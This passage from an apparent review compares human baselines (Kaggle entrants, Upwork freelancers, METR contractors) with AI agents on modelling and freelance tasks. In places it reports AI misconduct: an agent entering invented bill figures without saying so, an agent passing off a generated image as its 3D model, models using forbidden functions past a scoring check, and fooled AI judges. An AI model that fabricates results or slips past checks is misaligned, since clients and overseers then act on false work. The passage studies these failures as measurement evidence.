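Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running their own contest. The *AgentDS Technical Report* describes one that lasted ten days in October 2025. It had 17 challenges, including predicting hospital readmissions and how long food will keep, drawn from six industries. The contest drew more than 400 registrations, and 80 people in 29 teams submitted entries. Each team could make up to 100 submissions per challenge and use any AI tools, so the results are an AI-assisted baseline.

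GPT-4o's 14th place in this contest is out of date. In newer tests, three coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 placed 9th, 10th and 11th, with overall scores of 0.510, 0.458 and 0.382. The best team scored 0.860. GPT-5.5 scored 0.415 without working as an agent. It wrote one program for each challenge and could not run and revise it.

The scoring makes these places hard to interpret. For a challenge with n entrants, a team in place r receives

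q = (n + 1 − r) / n

so the winner gets 1 and the last team gets 1/n. A team that skips a challenge gets 0. The overall score averages the challenges within each industry and then averages the six industries. The median team scored only 0.156, most likely because many teams skipped most of the challenges. A team that won every challenge in one industry and ignored the other five would score 1/6, or about 0.167. GPT-4o scored 0.183 and would have ranked above it. GPT-4o's place in the middle of the field therefore owes a lot to attempting everything, which costs a language model almost nothing.

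Rank also hides differences between the models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.415, 0.391 and 0.325 when each wrote one program per challenge. All three rank 11th because no human team scored between them.

The report concludes that human expertise remains essential and that people working with AI do better than either alone. The contest only partly supports this. The agents had ten minutes for each of the 17 challenges, less than three hours in total, while the teams had ten days. The agents still placed above about two-thirds of the teams, and how they would do with ten hours is unknown. Every team was also free to use AI, so the contest has no results for people working without it and can't show that collaboration beats people working alone.

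The researchers also designed the challenges to be difficult for standard methods. They generated the data artificially, put some of the useful information into images, PDFs and other files outside the main table, and then checked that an ordinary model trained on the table alone did badly. This is a reasonable way to test industry knowledge, but it excludes the routine problems that an agent could solve with ordinary methods, and a business may have many of those.

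The agents' code gives the clearest evidence of what caused the gap. The agents tended to train standard models and made little use of the images, perhaps partly because ten minutes was too short to do much with them. The teams' own reports give other reasons. Some people compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges. Others rejected complicated features that AI had proposed after finding that these lowered their validation scores, or chose a model with a slightly worse validation score because the better one looked overfitted. People may overestimate their own contribution in such reports, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test different ways of working under controlled conditions.

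### What entrants do that agents don't

A leaderboard records where someone finished but not how they got there. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs that process from notebooks that Kaggle entrants saved publicly. It covers 4,465 histories from 134 contests, with the code at each saved version and a score for many of those versions. Language models labelled the changes between consecutive versions.

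Only seven of these contests also have agent runs, and 430 of the human histories come from those seven. The two agents are Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which works on one solution at a time, and MLEvolve, which keeps several candidate solutions and modifies them. Both ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, for up to 12 hours.

Entrants and agents differed most clearly in how they changed direction. Yan and colleagues counted a "pivot" whenever an entrant or agent changed the type of model, the representation of the data, the training objective or the validation method. Entrants did this in 25% of their steps, Codex in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%. In the steps after a pivot, entrants' scores improved more often than they fell, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out. Codex returned to an idea it had dropped only once, and MLEvolve never did. Strong entrants did so in 9% of the versions where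 it was possible, a rate that would have meant about 60 returns for Codex and 31 for MLEvolve. Of the strong entrants' returns, 78% ended with a better score than the version they had gone back to.

Entrants and agents also differed in how they worked on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. When entrants added or changed a model in an ensemble, the chance that their next version improved went up by 6.4 percentage points. When they only adjusted the weights of the existing models, it went down by 5.8 points. Such reweighting made up 78% of Codex's work on ensembles. A checklist that recorded only whether a builder used ensembles would have rated Codex above the top entrants.

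These are correlations, but the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave Codex about a page of advice based on what successful entrants do, such as combining models early and not making the same kind of change repeatedly, and reminded it with a checklist every 30 minutes. Scores rose in five of the seven contests and stayed about the same in the other two. Reminders without the advice didn't help, so the advice itself seems to have raised the scores.

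However, the two largest improvements came from runs that had barely worked. The score rose from 0.545, close to guessing, to 0.877 in a chest X-ray contest, and from 0.023 to 0.781 in a credit default contest. The advice may have prevented failures more than it taught Codex to work like an expert. Even with the advice, Codex switched between kinds of work in only 2.2% of its steps, compared with 13–14% for people.

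*Pro² Agent* provides separate evidence that diagnosing a problem first is useful. The agent keeps a written list of what might be limiting its score and tests one explanation at a time. On 22 of the easier contests in MLE-bench, its first complete solution earned a medal 57.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for an agent with the same models and tools that went straight to writing code.

The behavioural comparison in *TraceML* rests on only 13 agent runs, ten of Codex and three of MLEvolve. Four of the Codex runs made fewer than ten changes in 12 hours. The findings may therefore reflect these two programs, running on a small model, more than agents in general. The agents were also allowed to score their predictions on the final test as often as they liked, which MLE-bench normally forbids, and their best score counted as their result. Kaggle entrants usually get up to five submissions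 a day, and the final ranking uses a separate leaderboard. The agents' scores are therefore probably too high, and the real gap in skill may be wider than it looks.

The people in *TraceML* aren't typical entrants either. More than half of the histories come from users in Kaggle's three highest tiers, and *TraceML* includes only histories with at least five versions over at least three days, which leaves out people who gave up soon after entering.

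### Entrants in place of hired workers

Leaderboards allow only a rough comparison between paid workers and AI agents. FeatureHub's freelancers beat 18–25% of entrants, while a current agent beats the median entrant in 84% of contests. The agent is probably better than the freelancers were with 2.5 hours and the AutoML of 2017, but the freelancers did only one step of the work, and the agent had a whole day and nine more years of published methods. The two results also come from different contests with different entrants, and finishing in the top half can be much harder in one contest than in another.

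Freelancers and leaderboard entrants are both partly self-selected. Freelancers choose which adverts to answer, but researchers decide whom to accept and can test applicants' skills. Researchers also know how many of the people they paid produced nothing. FeatureHub reported that nine of its 41 freelancers submitted no features. A leaderboard leaves out everyone who downloaded the data and gave up before submitting. Freelancers also work on whatever problem the researchers picked, while entrants choose contests that suit them, so the top places in a contest on medical images may go to people who work with such images every day.

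Leaderboards usually don't record how long anyone worked or what hardware they used. One entry may have taken a single evening, while the next took a team three months. A leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost to hire people for the same job, but much better evidence of what people can achieve when they try hard. The 75 contests in MLE-bench offered an average prize of about $26,000, slightly more than it would cost to hire one freelancer full-time for three months at $45 an hour. The prize attracts hundreds or thousands of teams, most of which win no money and compete for practice, reputation or enjoyment, whereas freelancers get most of their pay whether or not the model is any good.

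Entrants also copy from one another, which Kaggle encourages. In *TraceML*, 23.7% of the histories contained at least one version nearly identical to code in somebody else's notebook. A good public notebook can lift hundreds of entrants to almost the same score. The median on such a leaderboard then reflects the best public solution, which may be well above what a typical entrant could have built alone. Because of this copying, 1,461 entries also provide much less information than 1,461 people working separately would.

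The same openness creates a risk that a model has seen published solutions during training. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-4o. It did no better in contests whose web pages and popular discussions it seemed to know well. When they rewrote the descriptions to disguise the contests, its medal rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.5% for the originals. They also disqualified code that was too similar to public notebooks. These results are reassuring for GPT-4o, but later models may remember more. Hired workers and agents can instead attempt a new problem with no published solution.

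Using only recent contests reduces the risk of memorised solutions, but people entering those contests can use AI too. NVIDIA describes how the winner of a March 2026 Kaggle practice contest guided several AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and combined 150 models chosen from 850 in the final solution. An agent that came second in that contest would have lost to a person using three language models. Older leaderboards come closer to measuring people working without AI, but their solutions have been online the longest.

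## Trials in which freelancers and AI agents did the same tasks

Clients want to know what a hired person would deliver, but leaderboards show what volunteers achieved, so researchers have to pay freelancers and give AI agents the same tasks. Two research teams have done this with freelancers from Upwork. Most of their tasks are office work, so the results are more useful for judging methods of comparison than for judging skill at machine learning.

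### Forty-eight recorded freelancers

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four AI agents on 16 tasks. Most of the tasks came from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company with its own websites for file sharing and chat. Each agent attempted each task once. Three freelancers did each task, which is too few to give a precise human score on any single task.

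The researchers chose freelancers by their portfolios and client ratings, and required relevant education and current work in the field. They didn't test anyone's skill, and they report that expertise varied. The freelancers could use any software, and about a quarter of the recorded workflows involved AI tools, so the human baseline includes AI-assisted work.

A recording program logged each freelancer's mouse and keyboard actions, with screenshots. The average recording contained 5,831 actions, which the researchers cut to 981 by merging successive keystrokes and scrolls. A language model then grouped these into larger steps so that the researchers could compare how people and agents worked. People and agents usually followed much the same order of steps but used different tools. People switched between programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while agents wrote code for nearly everything,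 including slides and logos.

A program checked each attempt at several checkpoints and gave credit for the stages completed. A "success rate" of 50% therefore means that the attempts earned half of the available credit, not that half of the tasks were finished.

| Skill | Tasks | Freelancers | Average of four agents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 4 | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% |
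| Engineering | 4 | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| Computation and administration | 4 | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% |
| Writing | 2 | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% |
| Design | 2 | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| All | 16 | 84.6% | 47.3% | 53.0% |

The last column favors the agents because it uses the best agent for each skill, while the freelancers' column is an average. The freelancers still lead in every row. Over all 16 tasks, the four agents scored between 31.6 and 50.1 points below them. The paper's text gives a slightly different range, 32.5–49.5%, and describes it in one place as the gap between the agents and people, and in another as the gap from the agents' own progress through the tasks.

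Some of the gap came from trouble accessing the test environment. In engineering, the agent Manus scored zero, and ChatGPT Agent had trouble getting into the simulated company's websites, probably because of security and login restrictions. Login failures are a real problem for a client, but they are weak evidence about whether an agent can program.

### One modelling task among sixteen

The four data analysis tasks were predictive modelling, a stock analysis with slides, a comparison of budgets with spending, and a check of attendance records. Only the first involves building a model, and Wang and colleagues don't publish a separate score for it. The freelancers' average across the four tasks is consistent with a predictive modelling score anywhere from 29%, if they were perfect on the other three, to 100%. Manus's average of 71.9% is consistent with any score.

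Of the other three agents, ChatGPT Agent averaged 61.5% on data analysis, OpenHands running on Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 40.6%, and OpenHands running on GPT-4o averaged 34.4%. The most serious fault was wrong calculations, which occurred in 37.5% of cases. The researchers attribute these errors to false assumptions about the instructions. In another 12.5% of cases, the agent got stuck while looking for the files.

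To address this second problem, the researchers had a person find the files for Manus, which then completed an analysis it had previously failed, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The data analysis score therefore partly measured how well agents could navigate a file-sharing website. A study of model building could avoid this by putting the data in the agent's working folder, as MLE-bench does.

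These results are for 2025 agents, and one of the underlying models, GPT-4o, was already a year old. Agents have since become much better at operating ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement describes a model that fills in online forms and updates customer records, and calls it the best in the world at using a computer. This is OpenAI's own description, but scores on freelance projects have also risen sharply since 2025. The gap in the table is therefore probably much smaller for current agents, particularly on tasks where the old ones failed because they couldn't open a file or read an image.

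### Savings and invented figures

Agents took 88.6% less time than the freelancers. Giving up early would also shorten an agent's time, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tasks that both sides had completed successfully. The agents still took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. Wang and colleagues also report that agents were up to 96.6% faster, but that figure is based on the number of actions, not time. An agent can write a whole file in one action, while a person's action may be typing a few words.

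The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4% less) and $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less). The researchers didn't estimate costs for the other two agents.

These percentages compare prices per attempt, regardless of quality. Dividing each price by the success rate gives about $29.30 for a full task's worth of credit from a freelancer, $4.75 from OpenHands with Claude and $2.72 with GPT-4o. The savings are then 84% and 91%, still large. But two half-correct spreadsheets are worth less than one correct spreadsheet, and someone has to check which parts are correct. The $22.40 that a client saves by using OpenHands with Claude would pay for less than 40 minutes of checking at $35 an hour.

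The checking matters because some agents made things up. In a task that involved copying figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, one agent couldn't read the images, so it entered plausible numbers instead and didn't mention this in its own notes. Another couldn't extract figures from company reports supplied with the task, so it searched the web for other copies. Those reports were public and the search may have done no harm, but with a client's private data the agent could have analysed the wrong files. Wang and colleagues call fabrication common but don't say how often it happened. They suspect that training may encourage it by rewarding agents for producing an output without checking whether it is right.

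A model builder could cheat in similar ways, by inventing missing records before training or by reporting an accuracy that nobody measured. Researchers would catch a false accuracy figure if they ran a held-out test themselves.

The checkpoints could also miss good work if the person who wrote the scoring program hadn't anticipated it. Two of the three freelancers who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, without being asked. Every agent produced a version for laptops only.

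### Hiring the cheapest acceptable bidder

*Tendem* compares freelancers, ChatGPT Agent and Tendem, a product in which an AI agent does the routine work and a human expert steps in or checks the result. Toloka, the company that makes Tendem, ran the study. The 94 tasks came from sales, operations, marketing and analysis. Five exploratory data analyses were the closest to model building, and no category covered training a model.

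Toloka posted each task on Upwork and took the lowest acceptable bid without negotiating. One freelancer did each task, and one rater graded each result without knowing where it came from. The raters had passed an entrance exam, and Toloka spot-checked many of the grades, but it doesn't report how often two raters would have agreed. A "good" result had to be ready for a client, with only trivial faults, if any.

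The rater judged 50 of the freelancers' results good (53.2%), compared with 38 of ChatGPT Agent's (40.4%). The rater judged 21.3% of the freelancers' results and 36.2% of the agent's bad, and the agent declined a further 4.3% of tasks. If the two were equally likely to produce a good result, a gap in good results at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. The freelancers were probably better, but the evidence is much weaker than for the lead of Tendem, which had 74.5% of its results rated good.

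Toloka's hiring rule probably lowered the human score. Freelancers may bid low because they are new and need the work, or because they have underestimated the task. Toloka did prefer people with a job success rate above 80%, but few applicants would fall below that if clients' ratings are as inflated as Filippas and colleagues found. The size of the effect is unknown because Toloka never hired anyone more expensive for the same task. The 84.6% in Wang and colleagues' study can't be used to estimate it, since the tasks and grading were different. Prices are also a poor guide, since Wang and colleagues selected people on their record and paid $24.79 per task, while Toloka selected on price and paid a median of $50.

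Some evidence suggests that real clients now hire more as Toloka did, giving more weight to price. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who analysed about 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, while the hourly rate became more useful. This makes a baseline chosen largely on price more realistic than it would have been in 2021, though it doesn't mean that clients simply take the cheapest bid.

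A better design would hire two people for each task, one chosen for a low price and one for a strong track record. Comparing their work would show what difference the higher pay makes. This needn't be expensive, since Toloka's 94 freelancers cost about $4,500 in total.

Toloka has a commercial interest in the result, because a weak human baseline makes its product look better. It emphasises that Tendem's median price was 36% lower than the freelancers', at $32 instead of $50. But a few tasks needed a lot of expert help, and Tendem's average price was 44% higher, at $69.20 instead of $48.00. The average matters most to a client with many tasks. Dividing it by the share of good results gives about $93 per good result from Tendem and $90 from the freelancers. The two prices also aren't equivalent, because Tendem's covers the cost of labour and AI use, with no mention of a profit margin, while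 a freelancer's bid is what a client pays.

### Thirty-five hours is not a working week

The median freelancer in *Tendem* delivered 35 hours after Toloka posted the task, while ChatGPT Agent took about six minutes. The 35 hours are calendar time, not working time, so the figures don't show that the agent works 350 times as fast.

On Toloka, the median wait before a freelancer started was 4.6 hours, and the median time from start to delivery was 26.8 hours. Treating all 26.8 hours as working time would be misleading, because a freelancer on a $50 job would then have earned $1.87 an hour. At a more plausible $30 an hour, $50 pays for an hour and 40 minutes of work, which would make the agent about 17 times as fast. This is only a rough guess from the price, but it is much closer to the factor of 8.5 that Wang and colleagues measured from recordings.

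Delivery time is still useful to a client with a deadline, but researchers can't use it to set an agent's time budget. An agent given 35 hours to match these freelancers would probably have around twenty times as long as the freelancers spent working.

### Freelancers who write the answer key

The tasks in *SUPER* involve getting other people's machine learning code to run, which is closer to model building than anything in the two studies above. The experts who wrote its answer key earned $30 to $40 an hour and had four hours per task, with up to two more if the researchers agreed. They were supposed to stop if installing the software took more than an hour. The researchers paid $6,580 for 50 solutions, or about $132 each.

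They kept 45 of the 50. They had also dropped a few tasks that the experts couldn't run because of incompatible software or the limits of Google Colab, the online service on which the experts worked. They also discarded finished solutions that wouldn't run in the agents' environment, for example because they needed a different version of Python. Every remaining task therefore has a working human solution that gets a perfect score when rerun.

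The best agent, which ran on GPT-4o, scored 16.3% on the same tasks. Comparing this with a score of 100% for the experts would be misleading, because the benchmark dropped any task that an expert failed but gave an agent zero for failing. A second expert with the same four hours would surely have missed some of the answers, which had to match the first expert's to within 0.01.

The agents also had clearer instructions than the experts who wrote the answer key. The experts had to report every choice that their instructions left open, such as how many examples to process at once, and the researchers added these choices to the agents' task description. However, the agents' commands could run for only 30 minutes in total.

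None of the tasks required the trained model to perform well. To keep costs down, the researchers avoided GPUs and limited computing to ten minutes, sometimes by training on only the first ten examples. When the researchers split the tasks into smaller problems, the agents did best on those that came with a clear error message. The agents solved 73% of the problems that involved running code on an ordinary processor, but only 27% of those that involved preparing data. These results are from 2024, and the models are long out of date.

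### Full marks by construction

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to freelance work in general. The researchers paid 358 Upwork freelancers an average of $41 per project for samples of their past work. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the finished product. The final set has 240 projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses. It leaves out work that evaluators can't easily judge in a web browser, including back-end programming, so it probably leaves out most model building too.

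Trained evaluators compare the agent's product with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work and it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does. The "automation rate" is the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeds. The freelancer's own product would always pass this test, so the human score is 100% by definition. The index also rates agents on an Elo-style scale, like the one used in chess, with the human score fixed at 1,000.

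This is a demanding standard. The freelancers had completed 89 earlier jobs on average and could choose which ones to sell, so the samples are probably among their better work. In effect, only the freelancers get best-of-k selection. If a second, equally good freelancer completed each brief and the evaluators never called a tie, the second freelancer would win only half of the comparisons, and fewer if the first had picked a favourite piece. An agent could therefore be as good as a typical freelancer and still have an automation rate of 50% or less.

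No agent has reached that level yet. The best one at launch, in October 2025, scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores from the index's developers: 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The center's newsletter, *AISN #76*, put Fable 5 at 16.1%, but the difference amounts to less than one project.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the agents also had a better setup than before. They could use more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each product until it approved it or the budget ran out. Each project could take up to 24 hours. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50, because Fable 5 costs more per token. The freelancers' median price was $200, so a successful agent isn't always much cheaper than a person.

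The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older AI models, but the judge was too lenient on newer ones, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products when people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and delivered an attractive picture that came from an image generator, not from the 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges often can't operate the software well enough to do that.

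The freelancers reported how long each project took them, and the median was 11.5 hours. Unlike in METR's software tasks, AI success rates don't fall on projects that took people longer. One reason is that the projects vary widely. An agent may finish several hours' worth of programming in minutes but be unable to transcribe a short piece of music. The freelancers' times may also be inaccurate, because they reported them after finishing the jobs, and such errors would hide a weak trend. Either way, the time a person takes is a poor measure of how difficult such varied work is for AI.

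### Paid jobs without a human score

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, tested AI agents on 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for on Upwork. They selected simple, fixed-price jobs with clear requirements. Freelancers with excellent records turned each job post into a list of 5 to 20 criteria and graded the agents' work against it. An agent counted as completing a job only if its work met every criterion marked critical or important.

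Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. On the 14 jobs in data science and analytics, which were mainly data analysis with a little machine learning, they completed 64%, 57% and 50% respectively, a difference of only two jobs between the first and last. The agents had no web access and only basic tools, so the same models might have done better with more.

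*UpBench* has no human score. A client's payment shows that the client accepted the work, but nobody graded that work against the criteria. Some of it might well have failed, because a client may overlook a missing column that a strict grader would mark as critical. Yi and colleagues concede that the criteria leave out taste and polish, so an agent could also pass them all with work that the client would have rejected. It would be fairly cheap to hire new freelancers for a sample of the jobs and have the same people grade their work without knowing who did it.

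The authors work for Upwork, which benefits when clients keep hiring people, and they argue that AI should support freelancers instead of replacing them. Their main evidence is that completion rates rose by 11 to 14 percentage points when an agent got feedback from a human expert and tried again. But they didn't let the agents try again without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt itself. Upwork also studies the market with OpenAI, whose *Work at the Frontier*, a joint project published in November 2026, reports larger budgets for AI-related freelance projects. These interests are a good reason to want a measured human score from someone else, though they don't make the findings wrong.

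Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession. *UpBench* has the same limitation because its graders excluded jobs that would have needed substantial follow-up questions, and freelancers may have an advantage in those jobs.

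### What the human score is worth to a client

Yi and colleagues also offer a formula for deciding whom to hire, and it shows why a missing human score matters. If a finished task is worth V to the client, the worker succeeds with probability s and the work costs c, the expected net value is

E = s × V − c

A person is more expensive than an agent but more likely to succeed. The two are equally good value when

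V* = (c_person − c_agent) / (s_person − s_agent)

For tasks worth more than V\*, the client should hire the person.

Wang and colleagues' figures provide an example if their success rates are treated as probabilities. A freelancer cost $24.79, while OpenHands with Claude cost $2.39 and succeeded 50.3% of the time. The table shows how the result changes with the human success rate.

| Assumed human success rate | Where it comes from | Task value above which a person is better |
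|---|---|---|
| 100% | Treating accepted work as the standard | $45 |
| 84.6% | Freelancers chosen on their record, in Wang and colleagues | $65 |
| 53.2% | Cheapest acceptable bidders, in *Tendem* | About $770 |

The last row combines results from different tasks and graders, so $770 isn't an estimate for any real job. But the same agent at the same price appears either to save money or to cost more in the end, depending on how the researchers obtained the human score.

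The formula also assumes that a failed task costs the client only the fee. A client who doesn't notice the failure and acts on invented figures can lose much more. If each unnoticed failure does $20 of damage, whether the person or the agent caused it, the threshold falls by $20, from $65 to $45 in the second row. In that row, if the damage is $65 or more, the person is the better choice for a task of any value.

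## Timed attempts by contractors in the agents' own working environment

In the Upwork trials, freelancers used their own computers and familiar software, while some agents lost points because they couldn't get into a website. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR instead had contractors work on Vivaria, the platform the AI agents ran on, with the same tools. Many of the tasks are in software engineering or security, but some involve training or repairing machine learning models, so this study is closer to model building than the office work in the Upwork trials.

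### How METR timed people

The main set has 97 tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions, any necessary files and a program that scores the result. One task is to work out conversion rules from examples and write a script that uses them to convert data from one format to another. Another is to write GPU code that makes a trading simulation 30 times faster. METR rates the first at 56 minutes and the second at eight hours.

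The contractors worked towards a target score. METR recorded their screens and audio, reviewed the recordings for cheating, and discarded attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Of about 460 attempts, 286 (62%) succeeded. Elsewhere the paper gives 558 attempts for the same 286 successes, probably because that total includes a separate group of eight-hour machine learning tasks. METR's overall total of more than 800 attempts also includes 249 by its own employees, on questions that take seconds, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

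METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times. For n successful attempts, this is

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the contractors' completion times. If one contractor takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to the occasional person who takes far longer than everyone else, and METR found that it predicted AI success better. If nobody succeeded under the proper conditions, METR's researchers estimated the length from informal test runs and similar tasks.

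Even carefully recorded times include work that has little to do with the problem. METR's researchers watched 50 of the recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit, so a ten-minute task might contain only two and a half minutes of work on the problem. The contractors also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding. An agent reads instructions in seconds and rarely needs to look up a command, so this overhead makes short tasks look harder for AI than they are.

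METR then uses the lengths to describe AI models. It assumes that a model's chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

and chooses the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR calls this the model's time horizon. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. This refers to the time contractors need, and o3 itself may have taken much less or more.

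### Paid to give up

The same calculation gives a time horizon for people. METR's contractors had a measured time horizon of about an hour and a half, although one might expect about eight hours, since they were paid for up to eight hours per task. METR notes in an appendix that, at the current rate of progress, the best models would overtake this in under seven months. But o3's time horizon in the same paper, 110 minutes, was already longer. Someone comparing the two figures could claim that an AI model had overtaken professionals with five years' experience.

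METR thinks the human figure is artificially low, largely because of how it paid contractors. It needed times from successful attempts, so it paid for successes, which gave contractors a reason to guess or give up early on a difficult task and move on to one where they expected to earn more. If the bonus were $200 (METR's actual amounts may have been quite different), a stuck contractor with a 20% chance of finishing in three more hours would expect to earn about $13 an hour in bonus by continuing. A new task with an 80% chance of success in two hours would bring an expected $80 an hour. The contractor would therefore have good reason to switch, even if another day's work would have solved the first task.

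The recordings support this explanation, since METR's reviewers saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. Other failures had different causes, such as a lack of subject expertise and perhaps boredom or interruptions. METR excludes all failed attempts when it calculates task lengths, partly because it believes many of them failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models.

That belief is only partly convincing, because AI models gave up early too. METR examined 32 failed runs by the model o1 and classified 16 as premature abandonment, which includes submitting an answer without checking it. It classified 8 of 31 failed runs by an older version of GPT-4 the same way. The models had a different reason for stopping, since they weren't chasing a bonus on another task. But METR counts an agent's early exit as a failure and ignores a contractor's, which is the double standard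 that Millière and Rathkopf described.

Leaving out failures is reasonable when researchers want to know how long a task takes someone who can do it, but not when they want to compare success rates. Neither 62% nor the hour-and-a-half horizon measures how often these professionals would succeed if they had a reason to keep trying. To measure that, researchers could pay for the full time allowed, tie the bonus to the quality of the result, and offer no other tasks until the time is up. They would collect fewer times from successful attempts for the same money, because contractors would spend more hours on tasks they never finish.

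### How missing failures shorten a task

Suppose that five contractors would need 2, 3, 5, 9 and 12 hours to finish a task, but anyone who hasn't finished after four hours gives up. Only the first two times enter the data, and their geometric mean is about 2.4 hours. If everyone had finished, it would have been 5.0 hours. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts at the task then appears to have a time horizon of 2.4 hours instead of 5.0. Counting only successes therefore makes tasks look shorter and AI models look less capable. The bonus for speed probably adds to this, since most engineers aren't competing to finish first.

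The error is worst on long tasks, where contractors often succeeded less than half the time. This affects the study's main finding that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If METR had rated every task at half its true length, all the horizons would be half as long but would still double at the same rate. METR calculates that this constant error would move the forecast date for month-long tasks by only about 0.6 years. But an error that grows with task length has the largest effect on the newest models, whose horizons depend on the longest tasks, so METR suspects that it has underestimated the pace of improvement.

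METR repeated the analysis using only the fastest successful time on each task, then using only the slowest, and the results were largely unchanged. These checks help account for differences in skill, but they can't correct for failed attempts because both use only successful ones.

Other biases affect the recorded times in opposite directions, and nobody has measured the net effect. The contractors had less background knowledge than a company's own staff, which lengthens the times, but METR thinks they were much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would shorten them.

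The same filter also favours AI in cost comparisons. METR reports that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than 10% of what a human expert would charge for the task. It assumes the expert is paid $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer. This comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs and of identifying them.

### Eight hours on machine learning problems

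METR's study includes seven open-ended machine learning tasks, which are its most relevant part for model building. In one, the builder further trains GPT-2, a small language model, to make it a good chatbot. In another, the builder has to recover as much performance as possible from a language model that has been partly scrambled. A third requires building a text-prediction model without division or exponentiation, which rules out many standard components. The others involve speeding up code, making forecasts from small training runs, and writing a program that gets GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems. None covers the whole process from raw data to a finished model, but several require training and tuning.

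METR recruited from the same pool of contractors and used similar incentives, but it replaced the target with a fixed limit of eight hours, in which contractors tried to get the highest score they could. They could also use AI tools on these tasks, which METR warns may have raised their scores.

Everyone got the same amount of time on these tasks, so METR rates each one at eight hours instead of measuring how long it takes. The results therefore need a different interpretation from those of the timed tasks. An agent's run counts as a success if it reaches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task.

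By this standard, o3 succeeded 40% of the time and o4-mini 27%, while none of the earlier models exceeded 11%. If contractors' scores were spread evenly around the average, a typical contractor would succeed only half the time, so o3 may have been fairly close to an ordinary contractor on these tasks, although not to the best ones. Success means something different in the main set, where a person and an agent could both reach the target every time.

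As with the medals in MLE-bench, an agent that falls just short of this pass mark gets no credit. For open-ended model building, publishing each person's score and the share of people the agent beats, as Kaggle's leaderboards do, would be more informative. Repeating the human attempts with current AI tools would also help, because these contractors had the assistants available by early 2025, and people with newer ones would probably set a higher standard.

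On the text-prediction task, AI models sometimes used forbidden functions indirectly, in ways the automatic scoring program couldn't detect. METR says this made no meaningful difference to its results. Recording every session at least lets researchers check whether contractors used similar tricks.

### Fourteen attempts to build a business agent

The people who built business agents for *AppSci-Bench* had half as much time but better AI help. They used Claude Code running on Opus 4.8, the same model as the AI builder. Two of them attempted each of the seven tasks. In describing this baseline, *AppSci-Bench* calls them applied scientists who hadn't written the tasks, but doesn't state how they were recruited or paid. They may therefore differ from METR's contractors in skill and motivation.

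| What the finished agent does | Two people | AI builder (mean of three successful builds) | Difficulty, rated by the people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Turns customer calls into records | 0.74, 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| Finds policy violations in documents | 0.66, 0.43 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Makes slides | 0.64, 0.43 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Handles airline bookings | 0.68, 0.56 | 0.61 | 4 |
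| Answers questions about customer data | 0.70, 0.51 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Helps bank customers | 0.21, 0.09 | 0.09 | 5 |

The AI builder beat both people only on the slides task, and scored between them on three others. Across all seven tasks, people averaged 58% and the AI builder 54%. Nearly all of this gap comes from the invoice task. On the other six, both averaged 51%. The AI builder's invoice results varied about as much as they would if two builds were nearly perfect and one was very bad, so a single build may account for most of the human lead.

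Two people per task can't establish a ranking this close. The two people's scores on the same task differed by 0.16 on average, while the AI builder's score differed from the people's average by only 0.11. With two different applied scientists, the order could easily have changed on several tasks.

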